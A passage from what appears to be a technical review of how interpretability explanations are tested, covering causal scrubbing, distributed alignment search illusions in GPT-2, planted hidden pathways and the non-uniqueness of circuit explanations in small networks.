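The gain from 88% to 93% came entirely from correcting the description of two heads' role, but a reader could not have told from the 88% that the description was wrong. Most strings that pass the count comparison also start with an opening parenthesis or fail some other check, so the two descriptions give nearly the same results on the data.

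The later drops are harder to interpret because a more detailed account permits more swaps. The test of the final account mixes up to 51 inputs in a single run and draws the information at each position of the string separately. Head 2.1 signals an unbalanced string if there is a fault at any position, so one misleading draw among 40 can change the answer.

The scale is also misleading, because shuffling the answers of a very confident model gives a huge loss, 4.30 in this case. About 26% of the test strings were balanced, so a model that gave every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of 0.57. By the formula, that model would recover 87%, more than the 72% recovered by the final account.

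The researchers acknowledged this. They expected the scrubbed model to do much better than a constant guess if its overconfidence were corrected, and its accuracy supports that expectation. It was right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. The account does capture something about the model, but 72% recovered loss doesn't mean that the researchers understood 72% of it.

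### What the usual story about induction heads left out

*Causal scrubbing: results on induction heads* (2022) applied the method to a language model with two attention layers and no MLPs. Suppose a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". The tokens of the name are "D", "urs" and "ley", so the model should predict "ley". In the usual explanation, a previous-token head in layer 0 records at each position which token came before it, and at the second "urs", an induction head in layer 1 attends to the position after the earlier "urs" and copies its token, "ley", to the output.

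The researchers tested this on ordinary web text that ended in tokens after which induction often helps. The model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads ran on an unrelated text. They used 0.213 as the baseline instead of the loss from shuffled answers, so an account that closes the whole gap of 0.053 recovers 100%.

They split the story into three claims. The induction heads' queries and values should depend only on token embeddings, and their keys only on what the previous-token head copies from the position before. The table shows the recovered loss in percent when they scrubbed one of these inputs or all three together:

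| Account | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual story | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| 1. Adds the typical effect of layer 0 on each token | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| 2. Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| 3. Leaves four layer-0 heads unrestricted for queries and keys | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| 4. Returns to 2, but describes three of those heads for queries | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |

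The usual story was most wrong about the query. The induction heads read the current token's embedding after layer 0 has transformed it in a predictable way, not the bare embedding. They also use more than one token of context, which presumably lets them distinguish a repeated "Durs" from a stray "urs". Three heads in layer 0 attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Account 4 models these heads as attending only to the current position, which has nearly the same effect because the copies have identical embeddings. The researchers preferred account 4 to account 3, despite its lower score, because it describes what the heads do.

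In every row, the combined score is within two points of the product of the other three. For the usual story, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. The method doesn't guarantee this pattern, but if it held more widely, an account with 20 claims that each recovered 97% would recover 54% overall. A low score may then reflect one large error or many small ones.

These results also test less of the functional account than the parenthesis results do. In the formal hypotheses, every node computes the identity, so two inputs count as equivalent only if they are the same. The scores therefore show which information reaches the induction heads and matters there, but not what the heads compute from it. The usual story may not have been meant to be complete. When the researchers asked some of the people who had proposed it to guess the recovered loss, the guesses were roughly right.

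### Where scrubbing and interchange interventions disagree

An interchange intervention usually changes a variable's value and tests whether the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing keeps each claimed value the same, replaces everything outside the account, and tests whether performance is unchanged. It does not compare the model's output with an output from the hypothesis.

*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) found that each method it examined accepts some hypotheses that others reject. Small examples show how this can happen.

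Causal scrubbing penalises an account for leaving out information the model uses, but not for including information it doesn't use. Suppose someone takes a correct account of the parenthesis checker and adds a head that has no effect on the output, labelled "counts the parentheses". Scrubbing replaces the head's activation with one from a string with the same count. The output doesn't change, so the score doesn't fall. An interchange intervention instead uses an activation from a string with a different count. If the label were right, this should sometimes change the answer, but it never does, so the label fails.

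Scrubbing can also miss an error in how an account combines its variables. In the XOR network with its output thresholded at 0.5, the rules "OR is true and AND is false" and "OR and AND differ" give the same result on every input. Copying h1 from (0,0) into a run on (1,1) makes OR false and AND true. The network then outputs 0, which refutes the second rule because it predicts 1. Scrubbing draws both activations to match a single reference input, so it never produces this combination, and both rules recover 100%.

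Other accounts pass an interchange test but fail scrubbing. Suppose one component stores a digit x, and two later components read it. One adds x to the output, and the other adds 1 − x if x is at least 5 and −x if it isn't, so the output is 1 when x is at least 5 and 0 otherwise. Someone might claim that all three components carry only whether x is at least 5. Swapping the stored digit changes the output as this account predicts, because both readers receive the same new digit. Scrubbing gives each reader its own replacement. If the first gets 6 and the second gets 9, the account predicts an output of 1, but the actual output is 6 + 1 − 9 = −2. An interchange intervention on either reader alone would also expose the error.

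It isn't clear how often such cases arise in trained models. In a comment on Redwood Research's post, one of the comparison's authors was unsure how severe or widespread the disagreements are. Geiger and colleagues (2025) express causal scrubbing, path patching and distributed alignment search in terms of causal abstraction, which makes the methods easier to compare, though they can still lead to different conclusions about the same account.

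### False accounts that pass

Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small programs whose workings they knew. One program added four digits from left to right. They scrubbed it under 24 hypotheses, one for each order of addition, and the loss rose as the claimed order got further from the real one. Swapping the first two digits, which makes no difference to any partial sum, did not raise the loss.

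The method did less well when errors could cancel. Another program added up a list but always overshot by 2. The last item in the list was either 1 or −1, and the false account was that the program ignored it. Scrubbing therefore replaced the last item at random. Half the time its value didn't change and the error stayed at 2. The error fell to 0 in a quarter of cases and rose to 4 in another quarter. The average remained 2, so the false account recovered 100%. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs and taking special care with models that do a task badly, since these leave more room for improvements that offset the damage.

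A false account can even raise the model's score under scrubbing. In an example from the *Causal scrubbing* appendix, a model is asked for a bit that it cannot compute. On easy questions a right guess scores 2 and a wrong one −1, so it guesses. On hard questions the scores are 10 and −20, so it answers "I don't know", which scores 0. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, it averages 0.25. According to the false account, the model gives its usual guess on easy questions and the correct answer on hard ones. For a hard question whose answer is 1, scrubbing may therefore substitute an easy question on which the model guesses 1. Because the account selects replacements this way, the scrubbed model gets half the hard questions right and answers "I don't know" to the rest, which raises its average to about 2.6.

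When the researchers split the input to the parenthesis checker's head 2.1 into several parts and drew them from different strings, recovered loss rose from 77% to 84%, even though the account had become more specific. They concluded that the gain was spurious, because mixing the parts had diluted misleading signals that normally occur together.

They suggest letting an adversary add details to the account and checking whether the score changes. Here, the adversary would require the parts to come from the same string, and the score would return to 77%. However, they had no general way to combine two accounts that divide up the model's computation differently.

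Some accounts pass because they are too coarse. Scheurer and colleagues built a program that checks whether 1/a is less than 1/b for positive digits, and described it in a single node as checking whether a is greater than b. The scrubbed loss was zero because the two checks always agree. The description matches the program's behaviour but doesn't explain how the program computes its answer. An account of the parenthesis checker with a single node, "the model determines whether the string is balanced", likewise recovers 100% of the loss. Breaking an account into steps makes it easier to refute, so a recovered loss is informative only alongside the account being tested. Redwood Research preferred more specific accounts but left open how to measure specificity.

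### Cost and present use

A full hypothesis takes so much work to write that even the induction-head researchers didn't write theirs out formally. Causal scrubbing also treats every path through the hypothesis separately, so in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the hypothesis's size. It needs pairs of inputs that have exactly the same values under the hypothesis, and these may not exist. For example, few texts have a particular first name at three given positions and a particular surname after each one. Heads that encode continuous quantities pose a similar problem, because the standard algorithm doesn't allow swaps between values that are merely close.

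One of the method's authors admitted a few months after publication that he no longer knew what the percentages meant. In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, wrote that the team had given up interpretability research because of the results.

He thinks few others took up the method because it is tedious to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and researchers put little effort into checking whether their explanations are faithful. He also thinks the explanations really are bad, and that nobody has produced a very faithful one for a model beyond toy size. Another reader of the post worried that the method is too strict about what counts as a circuit.

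Researchers have used causal scrubbing with more success on toy models, including networks trained on modular arithmetic. There is little sign that they routinely used it on language models in 2025 and 2026. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, for example, has no track for it. However, *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, an undated documentation page for a toolkit that checks claims about mechanisms, lists a script for it.

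## Can patching a subspace create an effect the model does not normally use?

Patching a subspace found by distributed alignment search (DAS) can produce exactly the output that an algorithm predicts, even if the model does not normally use that subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a single direction can change the answer through a route that the model does not use on ordinary inputs. They called this an interpretability illusion.

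Zhengxuan Wu (not the Wu whose team studied permutation networks), Atticus Geiger and colleagues rejected the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)’s “Interpretability Illusion” Arguments* (2024). They invented DAS, and Geiger is also a co-author of the ICLR 2024 version of the paper they criticise.

### Combining a disconnected direction with a dormant one

The smallest subspace is a single direction, given by a vector v of length 1. Let act_A be a component's activation on a source prompt A and act_B its activation on a base prompt B. Their projections onto v, p_A and p_B, are the dot products of v with each activation. With one direction, the swap that DAS makes from A into B reduces to

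act_new = act_B + (p_A − p_B)·v

The patch can change the output only if the two prompts differ along v and later layers respond to movement along v. A direction that the model uses to carry some quantity has both properties. But v can also get them from two unrelated directions:

- A causally disconnected direction, d, differs between the prompts, but its value never affects the output.
- A dormant direction, m, has almost the same value on all real inputs, but pushing it would change the output.

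Patching along d does nothing because later layers ignore it, and patching along m does nothing because the two prompts have the same value there. Now suppose d and m are perpendicular and v is an equal mix of them, (d + m)/√2. Only the d part differs between the prompts, so

p_A − p_B = (d_A − d_B)/√2

where d_A and d_B are the projections onto d. The patch moves the activation by this amount along v, which means by (d_A − d_B)/2 along d and by the same amount along m. Later layers ignore the movement along d but respond to the movement along m. The patch has therefore used a difference that the model ignores to push a direction that the model normally leaves alone. An equal mix gives the strongest push, because the push is proportional to cos α · sin α, where α is the angle between v and d, and this peaks at 45°.

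Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x, three hidden units and one output y:

h = x·w1, with w1 = (1, 0, 1)

y = w2·h, with w2 = (0, 2, 1)

The hidden state is (x, 0, x) and the output is x. The unit h1 is disconnected, h2 is dormant, and h3 carries the input to the output. Take x = 1 as the base and x′ = 3 as the source, and let v be (1, 1, 0)/√2. The projections are 3/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds (1, 1, 0) to the base's hidden state:

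| Direction patched | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Equal mix of h1 and h2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

Patching the mix leaves h3 at its base value of 1, yet the network outputs 3, as it does when h3 is patched. Both directions would have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. The two patches differ only in the hidden state. Patching the mix produces (2, 1, 1), which never occurs in an ordinary run because h2 is 0 on every input.

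### A direction in MLP layer 8 of GPT-2 small

In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers use that signal. MLP layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues found that it contributes little to the task.

MLP layers have many disconnected directions. Layer 8 has 3,072 hidden units, and its down-projection matrix W_out maps their activations to a 768-dimensional output. The kernel of W_out, the set of vectors it maps to zero, therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions. Changing the activations along directions in the kernel can't affect anything later in the model.

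Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction among these hidden activations, at the last token, that made the model behave as if the two names had changed places. They did the same for the residual stream after layer 8. They trained on two sentence templates and tested on a third, with new names, objects and places. Their main measure was the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD):

FLDD = 1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before it)

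At 0% the patch has no effect, at 100% it removes the model's preference for the right name, and above 100% the model favours the wrong one. They then split each direction into a part that later computation ignores and a remainder, and patched along each. The table gives the average FLDD in percent, with IIA in brackets:

| What they patched | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
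| Whole activation | −8 (0.0) | 123.6 (54.8) |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7 (4.2) | 140.7 (74.8) |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 (0.2) | 127.5 (63.1) |
| The disconnected part alone | 0 (0.0) | 13.9 (0.4) |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction has no effect by itself, yet removing it cuts the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. Replacing all 3,072 activations makes the model slightly more confident in the right name, which would be strange if the layer passed on the names' positions. The two parts of the direction have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the predicted equal mix. As expected of a dormant pathway, the layer's output along the direction that most affects the name movers' attention depends only weakly on the order of the names before the patch, but strongly afterwards.

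The effect of patching the residual-stream direction hardly depends on the direction's disconnected part. Later components together read every direction of the stream, so Makelov and colleagues used a looser test, counting as disconnected whatever the query matrices of the three name movers do not read. Their other evidence didn't depend on this choice. The direction that most shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other, calculated without DAS, had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the DAS direction, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-inhibition heads, which are expected to write the signal, were also the only heads whose output along the DAS direction depended on the order of the names.

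Patching one direction shifts the output more than patching the whole stream, which is a little odd. Removing the part of the direction that does not affect the name movers lowers the figure from 140.7% to 127.5%, near the whole stream's 123.6%, so a small amount of the same mixing may be occurring here too.

Using more directions did not remove the problem. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP layer gave an FLDD of 62%. This fell to 17% when the researchers patched the disconnected and connected parts as separate directions. In the residual stream, the same change made little difference (190% before and 200% after).

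### Random weights and the expected prevalence

Makelov and colleagues also tested whether MLP layer 8 helps with IOI in some way that earlier work missed. They gave an MLP random weights, scaled so that its outputs were the same size as the real layer's. They then ran DAS on the random MLP's activations and added to the real layer's output only the change that the patch had caused in the random MLP's output. The resulting direction reduced the logit difference more than the original direction had. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so the DAS result seems to depend more on the layer's position than on what the layer has learned.

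Makelov and colleagues expect illusory directions wherever one component writes a feature to the residual stream, a later one reads it, and an MLP layer lies between them. The layer's hidden units receive the feature with the rest of the stream. The nonlinearity mostly preserves the separation between the feature's two values, even within the kernel of W_out, so a suitable disconnected direction should exist. Because W_out has full rank, some combination of hidden units can also write any direction back to the stream. Known circuits use few MLP layers, so it would be surprising if every layer with such a direction took part in the task. However, they found illusory directions in only two tasks, and the wider claim is a prediction.

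### Editing facts

Their other task was factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. For one MLP layer at a time, they trained a direction in the hidden activations so that patching along it from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" would change the answer from Paris to Rome. The patches often succeeded, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part or patched the whole MLP activation.

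This has a bearing on ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 for changing a fact by editing a model's weights. ROME adds a rank-1 matrix, the product of one column and one row, to the down-projection of an MLP layer:

W_new = W_out + a·bᵀ

For a hidden activation u, the edit adds (b·u)·a to the layer's output. A patch along v adds (p_A − p_B)·W_out·v. The two are equal at the patched token if a = (p_A − p_B)·W_out·v and b·act_B = 1, so every patch along one direction has a matching edit. Unlike a patch, an edit is permanent and applies at every token, but the matching edits changed the model's answers about as often as the patches did.

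The match in the other direction is only approximate. Makelov and colleagues took ROME edits and looked for a vector v, of any length, such that replacing each activation u with u − (v·u)·v had nearly the same effect. They found close matches in layers 20 to 35. They scored each edit by how far it moved the new answer's probability from its original value towards 1. When they removed the disconnected part of v, every score fell below 0.001.

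Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Dormant pathways could explain this, because an edit can create a route to the new answer in a layer that didn't help produce the old one. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the model had stored the fact in the edited layer, though this isn't a defect in an editing method, which is supposed to change the model.

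### The reply

Wu and colleagues argue first that the test rejects good explanations. Everyone agrees that h3 carries the input in the toy network, but the output depends only on 2·h2 + h3, so later computation also ignores part of the h3 direction. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With x = 1 and x′ = 3, using only the remainder in the patch formula gives an output of 1.4 instead of 3. Only 20% of the effect survives, so the test flags h3 as an illusion.

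The same arithmetic gives 1.8 for the mix of h1 and h2, so the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and does better than the faithful one. However, both figures depend on leaving the remainder at its original length. Makelov and colleagues describe patching the subspace that the remainder spans, which amounts to rescaling it to length 1. Both patches then give 3, because the output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), which both of them now patch. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make h3 look worse, but their formula doesn't give the difference between the two patches after rescaling. The test doesn't identify h3 as the better direction in either version, so Wu and colleagues are right that it doesn't work in the toy network. In GPT-2 small, where the output of W_out depends on 768 dimensions instead of one, rescaling doesn't guarantee that a direction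 passes the test, and the MLP direction did lose most of its effect.

Wu and colleagues also argue that most faithful representations will have a disconnected part, because activations vary in whatever directions the inputs move them, and nothing keeps this variation out of directions that later layers ignore. They agree that the pattern in MLP layers will be common, but they see it as a fact about distributed representations that interpretability methods should be able to discover. This is a good reason not to reject a direction just because it has a disconnected part. But it doesn't explain why replacing the whole MLP activation failed to change the answer, and the reply does not discuss the random-weights result.

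They also dispute that DAS was fooled in the IOI experiment. They take an IIA of 4.2%, for a model that gets 91.6% of the sentences right, to mean that DAS found nothing in the MLP layer. They consider FLDD misleading because it can be large when behaviour hardly changes. For example, a patch that lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 gives an FLDD of about 50%. But the model in that example has almost no preference, whereas the average logit difference in these sentences was about 3.3. At that average, a typical fall of 46.7% would reduce the odds for the right name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

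Wu and colleagues' own rerun shows that an IIA near zero is weak evidence that a patch has found nothing. They looked for the position signal one direction at a time and, much as before, got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP activations. They also got 0% for every individual attention head in layer 8, including heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as S-inhibition heads. Yet when they searched over all the heads jointly, leaving out either of those two caused the largest drops in IIA. A component can evidently matter even if swapping it alone almost never changes the top answer.

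The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, which is a trivial algorithm, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts. The experiment shows that dormant pathways can change a factual answer, but it provides little evidence about what DAS finds when researchers train it on many examples and test it on new ones. This objection applies less to the comparison with ROME, which starts from ROME's edits and doesn't use DAS.

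Wu and colleagues also object to inferring causes from plots of how activations vary along each part of a direction. The objection is fair for the plots, but the main evidence came from patching the parts.

### Which directions belong to the model?

Makelov and colleagues concede that "faithful" and "illusory" are artificial labels in the toy network. One can describe its hidden layer with three new perpendicular axes, starting with the mix of h1 and h2. The hidden state's component along that axis is x/√2, which the output layer multiplies by √2 to recover x. The component along the second axis varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the component along the third is always zero but would affect the output if changed. In this description the mix carries the signal, and h3 combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

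Wu and colleagues describe the ambiguity as a choice between computing x and computing x − x + x, both of which fit the network. The direction (h1 + h2)/√2 contributes x to the output, (h2 − h1)/√2 contributes −x, and h3 contributes x. Patching the first direction from 1 to 3 gives an output of 3 − 1 + 1 = 3.

MLP layer 8 might likewise contain two subspaces that both carry the names' positions and whose effects normally cancel. Replacing the whole activation would change both and leave the answer unchanged, while patching only one would stop them from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out for any particular layer, and they acknowledge that whole components sometimes counteract each other, as with the negative name movers. They still think it unlikely, because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components.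 The random-weights result also suggests that such pairs of subspaces exist whether or not they were useful in training.

They add that real models have boundaries that the toy network lacks. In the toy network, h3 is in the same layer as h1 and h2, so a rotation can mix them freely. In GPT-2, the signal bypasses the MLP layer through the residual stream, so a similar rotation would have to mix MLP activations with the stream. They think this would make explanations worse, since attention heads and MLP layers seem to do different kinds of work. Earlier circuit research supports this assumption about which units an explanation should use, but the patching results don't prove it.

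The two teams largely agree about the measurements, including that name position is mainly in the residual stream around layer 8, but they disagree about what a successful patch is evidence of. Patching the MLP direction does give an experimenter some control over GPT-2's answer. The patch is much weaker evidence of mechanistic correctness, because the control experiments count against that interpretation unless one accepts the cancelling-subspaces account.

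### Swaps that leave the normal range

The hidden state (2, 1, 1) in the toy network is an example of a wider problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Satchel Grant and colleagues, shows that patched activations often differ from any that the model produces by itself. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. With enough swaps, nearly every shape has this problem except a box aligned with the coordinates. The researchers also measured a shift away from natural activations when they applied three methods to language models: DAS, sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and adding the average difference between two classes of input.

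Such a shift is often harmless. If its direction doesn't affect later layers, or if those layers respond only to the sign of a value and the sign stays the same, the rest of the computation proceeds as usual. The shift causes problems when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs.

Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three hidden ReLU units that outputs class A when the units' sum is positive. The third unit is off for every natural input of either class. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class B activation turns the third unit on and leaves the other two off, so the network outputs class A because of a unit that is never on for real class A inputs. Moving the patched activation to the nearest point between natural class A activations removes the effect. But that point is the average of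 the network's two class A activations, and the network wouldn't output class A for it, so a point between natural activations is not necessarily natural itself.

A patch may also look harmless in one context and cause a different error in another. In an extended version of the same network, the patched activation gives class A in most contexts, but a third class, C, when a certain background signal is present. Without the patch, that signal is too weak to produce C.

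Grant and colleagues added a term to DAS's training objective that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this term a small weight brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In synthetic tasks, training on a version of the term alone gave directions that transferred better to classes left out of training. The researchers caution that a smaller shift from natural activations lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't remove it, and they leave open how to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones.

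### Planting hidden pathways

To test this question, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway consists of 24 extra units whose thresholds lie just above the highest value that any test prompt produces, so the units stay off on those prompts and the model's answers don't change. A patch that pushes activations in later layers past a unit's threshold turns that unit on. Switching the units off again shows whether the patch's effect depended on them.

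The tasks were to choose "he" or "she" and to choose a singular or plural verb. On the pronoun task, when DAS trained on a model with planted pathways, 81–100% of its successful patches got most of their effect from those pathways (excluding the best-hidden type, described below). On the verb task, the share ranged from under 10% in GPT-2 to 47–76% in Qwen. These figures show that gradient descent will exploit such a pathway if one is there, but not how often hidden pathways occur in ordinary models, since Liu and Chen made theirs strong. All the patches were to the residual stream, so patching there doesn't guarantee a faithful result.

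The shift at the patched location was a poor warning that a patch worked through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen scored each measure by how often it ranked a success that needed the planted pathway above one that didn't, with 0.5 being chance. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Patches that relied on the planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations than those that worked through the model's own mechanism. This may be because a strong planted pathway needs only a small change in activation, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one.

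They got better results by looking at later layers. Their method records the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that have the same answer as the patched run. It then repeats the patched run with every neuron held within its range and measures how much of the preference for the answer disappears. The score was 0.82 or higher for the three types of pathway that push individual neurons out of range. The fourth type spreads its effect over 128 neurons and keeps each one within its normal range, so only the combination is unnatural. Its score was between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing combinations of neurons helped in some cases, but no variant was reliable on Qwen's pronoun task.

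Penalising unnatural activity in later layers during DAS training also helped. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, the penalty cut the share of successes that depended mainly on the three more visible types of pathway from nearly all to under 5%. The success rate also fell, from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty was less effective when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the subspace that carried the real signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but nearly all of its successes on that task were still false.

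In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. The possible exceptions came from Qwen, when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the direction it would normally find and the main directions of variation. Under these restrictions, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task depended heavily on out-of-range neurons, though nobody knows whether these relied on a mechanism the model does not normally use.

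The low rates are reassuring about patches to the residual stream, but they don't contradict the results from MLP layer 8. Liu and Chen did not patch the hidden activations of MLP layers, where Makelov and colleagues expect the problem. Liu and Chen's check also covers only later MLP neurons at the last token, and it detected at most 2.6% of the false successes that used the fourth type of planted pathway. Hidden pathways of that type, or ones that run through attention, could be common even though the measured rates are low.

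### Checks for a subspace patch

These studies support several checks before anyone concludes that a model uses a subspace:

1. Patch the whole component as well. If a direction changes the answer and the component that contains it does not, either the patch has created the effect or the component has parts that normally cancel.
2. Remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore, and patch along what remains. In an MLP layer, the down-projection's kernel identifies that part exactly. In the residual stream, researchers first have to decide which later components count. A large loss of effect is a reason for suspicion, though the toy network shows that it isn't proof.
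3. Find out which components write to the direction on ordinary inputs and which ones read it. This was some of the best evidence for the residual-stream direction in IOI, and it doesn't depend on the patch having worked.
4. Repeat the search with random weights in the component. If DAS does as well there, its success in the trained component is not evidence of anything the component learned.
5. Train and test on different examples, and include swaps for which the right prediction isn't simply the source's answer.
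6. Compare later activity with natural runs that give the same answer, hold out-of-range neurons within their usual limits, and try the patch in varied contexts. Distance from natural activations at the patched location is worth reporting, but a small distance is no reason to trust the result.

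## Does passing an interchange test single out one account?

If a direction passes every check on subspace patching, that is good evidence that the model uses the proposed variable. It is weaker evidence for the whole account containing that variable, because a different account of the same network may pass the same tests.

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if enough data would settle its value uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* applies the term to explanations of neural networks and examines whether only one explanation passes the usual tests. The researchers studied networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation, and nearly all of these networks had several explanations with perfect scores. A later theorem shows that almost any algorithm fits almost any network if researchers put no limits on the alignment map.

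### Counting the accounts of a tiny network

Researchers usually either find a circuit that reproduces the outputs and then work out what its components compute, or start with an algorithm and search the activations for its variables. The second approach uses interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) to judge the match. The study tried both on networks with two inputs and two small hidden layers, trained to compute logic gates such as XOR.

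In the circuit-first search, the researchers listed the subnetworks that connect the inputs to the output, ran each one alone, and kept those that got every answer right. For each of these circuits, they then listed, layer by layer, the logic gates that each neuron could be computing. A gate fits a neuron if a threshold separates the activations for which the gate should give 1 from those for which it should give 0. An interpretation is a choice of one fitting gate for every neuron in the circuit.

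The algorithm-first search started with a list of formulas for the target gate that use only AND, OR and NOT. XOR has 56 such formulas up to a depth of three. The search then tested every possible mapping from each formula's intermediate steps to groups of neurons. It kept the mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, unless another mapping already covered them.

One XOR network with three neurons in each hidden layer had 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The researchers tried only two algorithms on this network and found 159 perfect mappings, with some for each algorithm, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

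Interchange interventions reduce the number of candidate accounts. Across many networks of this size, trained on various gates, the circuit-first search found an average of about 107,000 interpretations per network, while the algorithm-first search found an average of 2.7 algorithms and about ten mappings. The comparison is rough because the searches allowed different kinds of gates.

Larger networks had many more accounts. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation. To keep the search manageable, the researchers skipped circuits that used 70% or more of the network, so the real numbers of interpretations are higher.

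They also trained networks of a fixed size on one to six gates at once, expecting that networks trained on more gates would have fewer alternative accounts. The number of accounts fell with each added gate up to four, but beyond that the change was not statistically significant. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which do many things at once. But language models are also vastly larger, and larger networks had more accounts. Longer training modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of mappings per algorithm.

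The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST. It had two layers of 128 neurons, then three layers of three neurons and a single output. They searched only the part from the first three-neuron layer onwards and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Each can be combined with the whole earlier part to form a perfect circuit for the full network, which therefore has at least 3,209. The result extends to real images, but the searched part is about as small as the toy networks. The search doesn't show how much circuits could vary in the large layers, where most of the computation happens.

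### When two accounts conflict

Two accounts can both be true if they differ in level of detail or explain different behaviours. The study therefore counts two accounts as incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour by the same kind of simplification but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

By this definition, some of the conflicts are less serious than the totals suggest. In a second XOR network, the researchers list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. In half of them, one first-layer neuron computes NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) and another computes NOR (1 only when both inputs are 0). In the other half, the roles are reversed. The reported thresholds show that both neurons have their highest value when neither input is 1, a lower value when one is, and their lowest when both are, so a threshold below the middle value gives NAND and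 one above it gives NOR. The description "both neurons fall as the number of ones rises" fits all 24 interpretations. They conflict because the search requires every variable to be 0 or 1, much as someone might read OR from a hidden unit that counts ones.

Other interpretations of the circuit differ only on combinations that never occur in ordinary runs. In one, the output is 1 whenever the second-layer neuron p is low. In another, the output is 1 only when p is low and the other second-layer neuron, q, is high. Both fit the real inputs, where q is always high when p is low. But q is low on the input (1,1), and copying that value into a run on (0,1) makes both neurons low. The first interpretation then predicts 1 and the second predicts 0, so a single interchange intervention would rule out at least one of them. The circuit-first search couldn't rule out either one because it checked interpretations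 only on ordinary runs.

Accounts that pass interchange tests can also differ less than they appear to. In the same network, four of the 56 formulas had perfect mappings. One is true when OR and NAND are both true, and another is true when neither NOR nor AND is true. These two use the same neurons with 0 and 1 swapped, so they are arguably one account in two notations. The other two are a similar pair with a redundant step. The researchers say they excluded trivial variations such as negated gates from their larger experiments, so it is unclear how much such pairs affect the main totals.

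The differences in location are more substantial. In this network, two first-layer neurons could each serve as the OR variable with an IIA of 100%. Swapping can change OR for both neurons, so the accounts conflict only when one adds that OR is located solely in its neuron. Papers often imply this when they present "the circuit" for a task, and the study lists several that do.

Perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) supports the claim that a location can play a certain role when someone swaps its activations, but it doesn't rule out other locations or algorithms that would do as well. Ruling them out requires searching for them, which is possible in a network with six hidden neurons but not in a language model.

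### Why an unlimited map fits any algorithm

Each mapping in those experiments only sorted activations into 0 and 1. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is more flexible because it rotates the activations before swapping part of them. An even more flexible map could bend or rearrange the activation space in any way. It would only have to be reversible, so that researchers could transform the activations, swap some coordinates and transform them back.

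Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with such maps any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, given a few assumptions. The interventions in the theorem use only values that come from runs on real inputs, including runs with earlier swaps. The assumptions are:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
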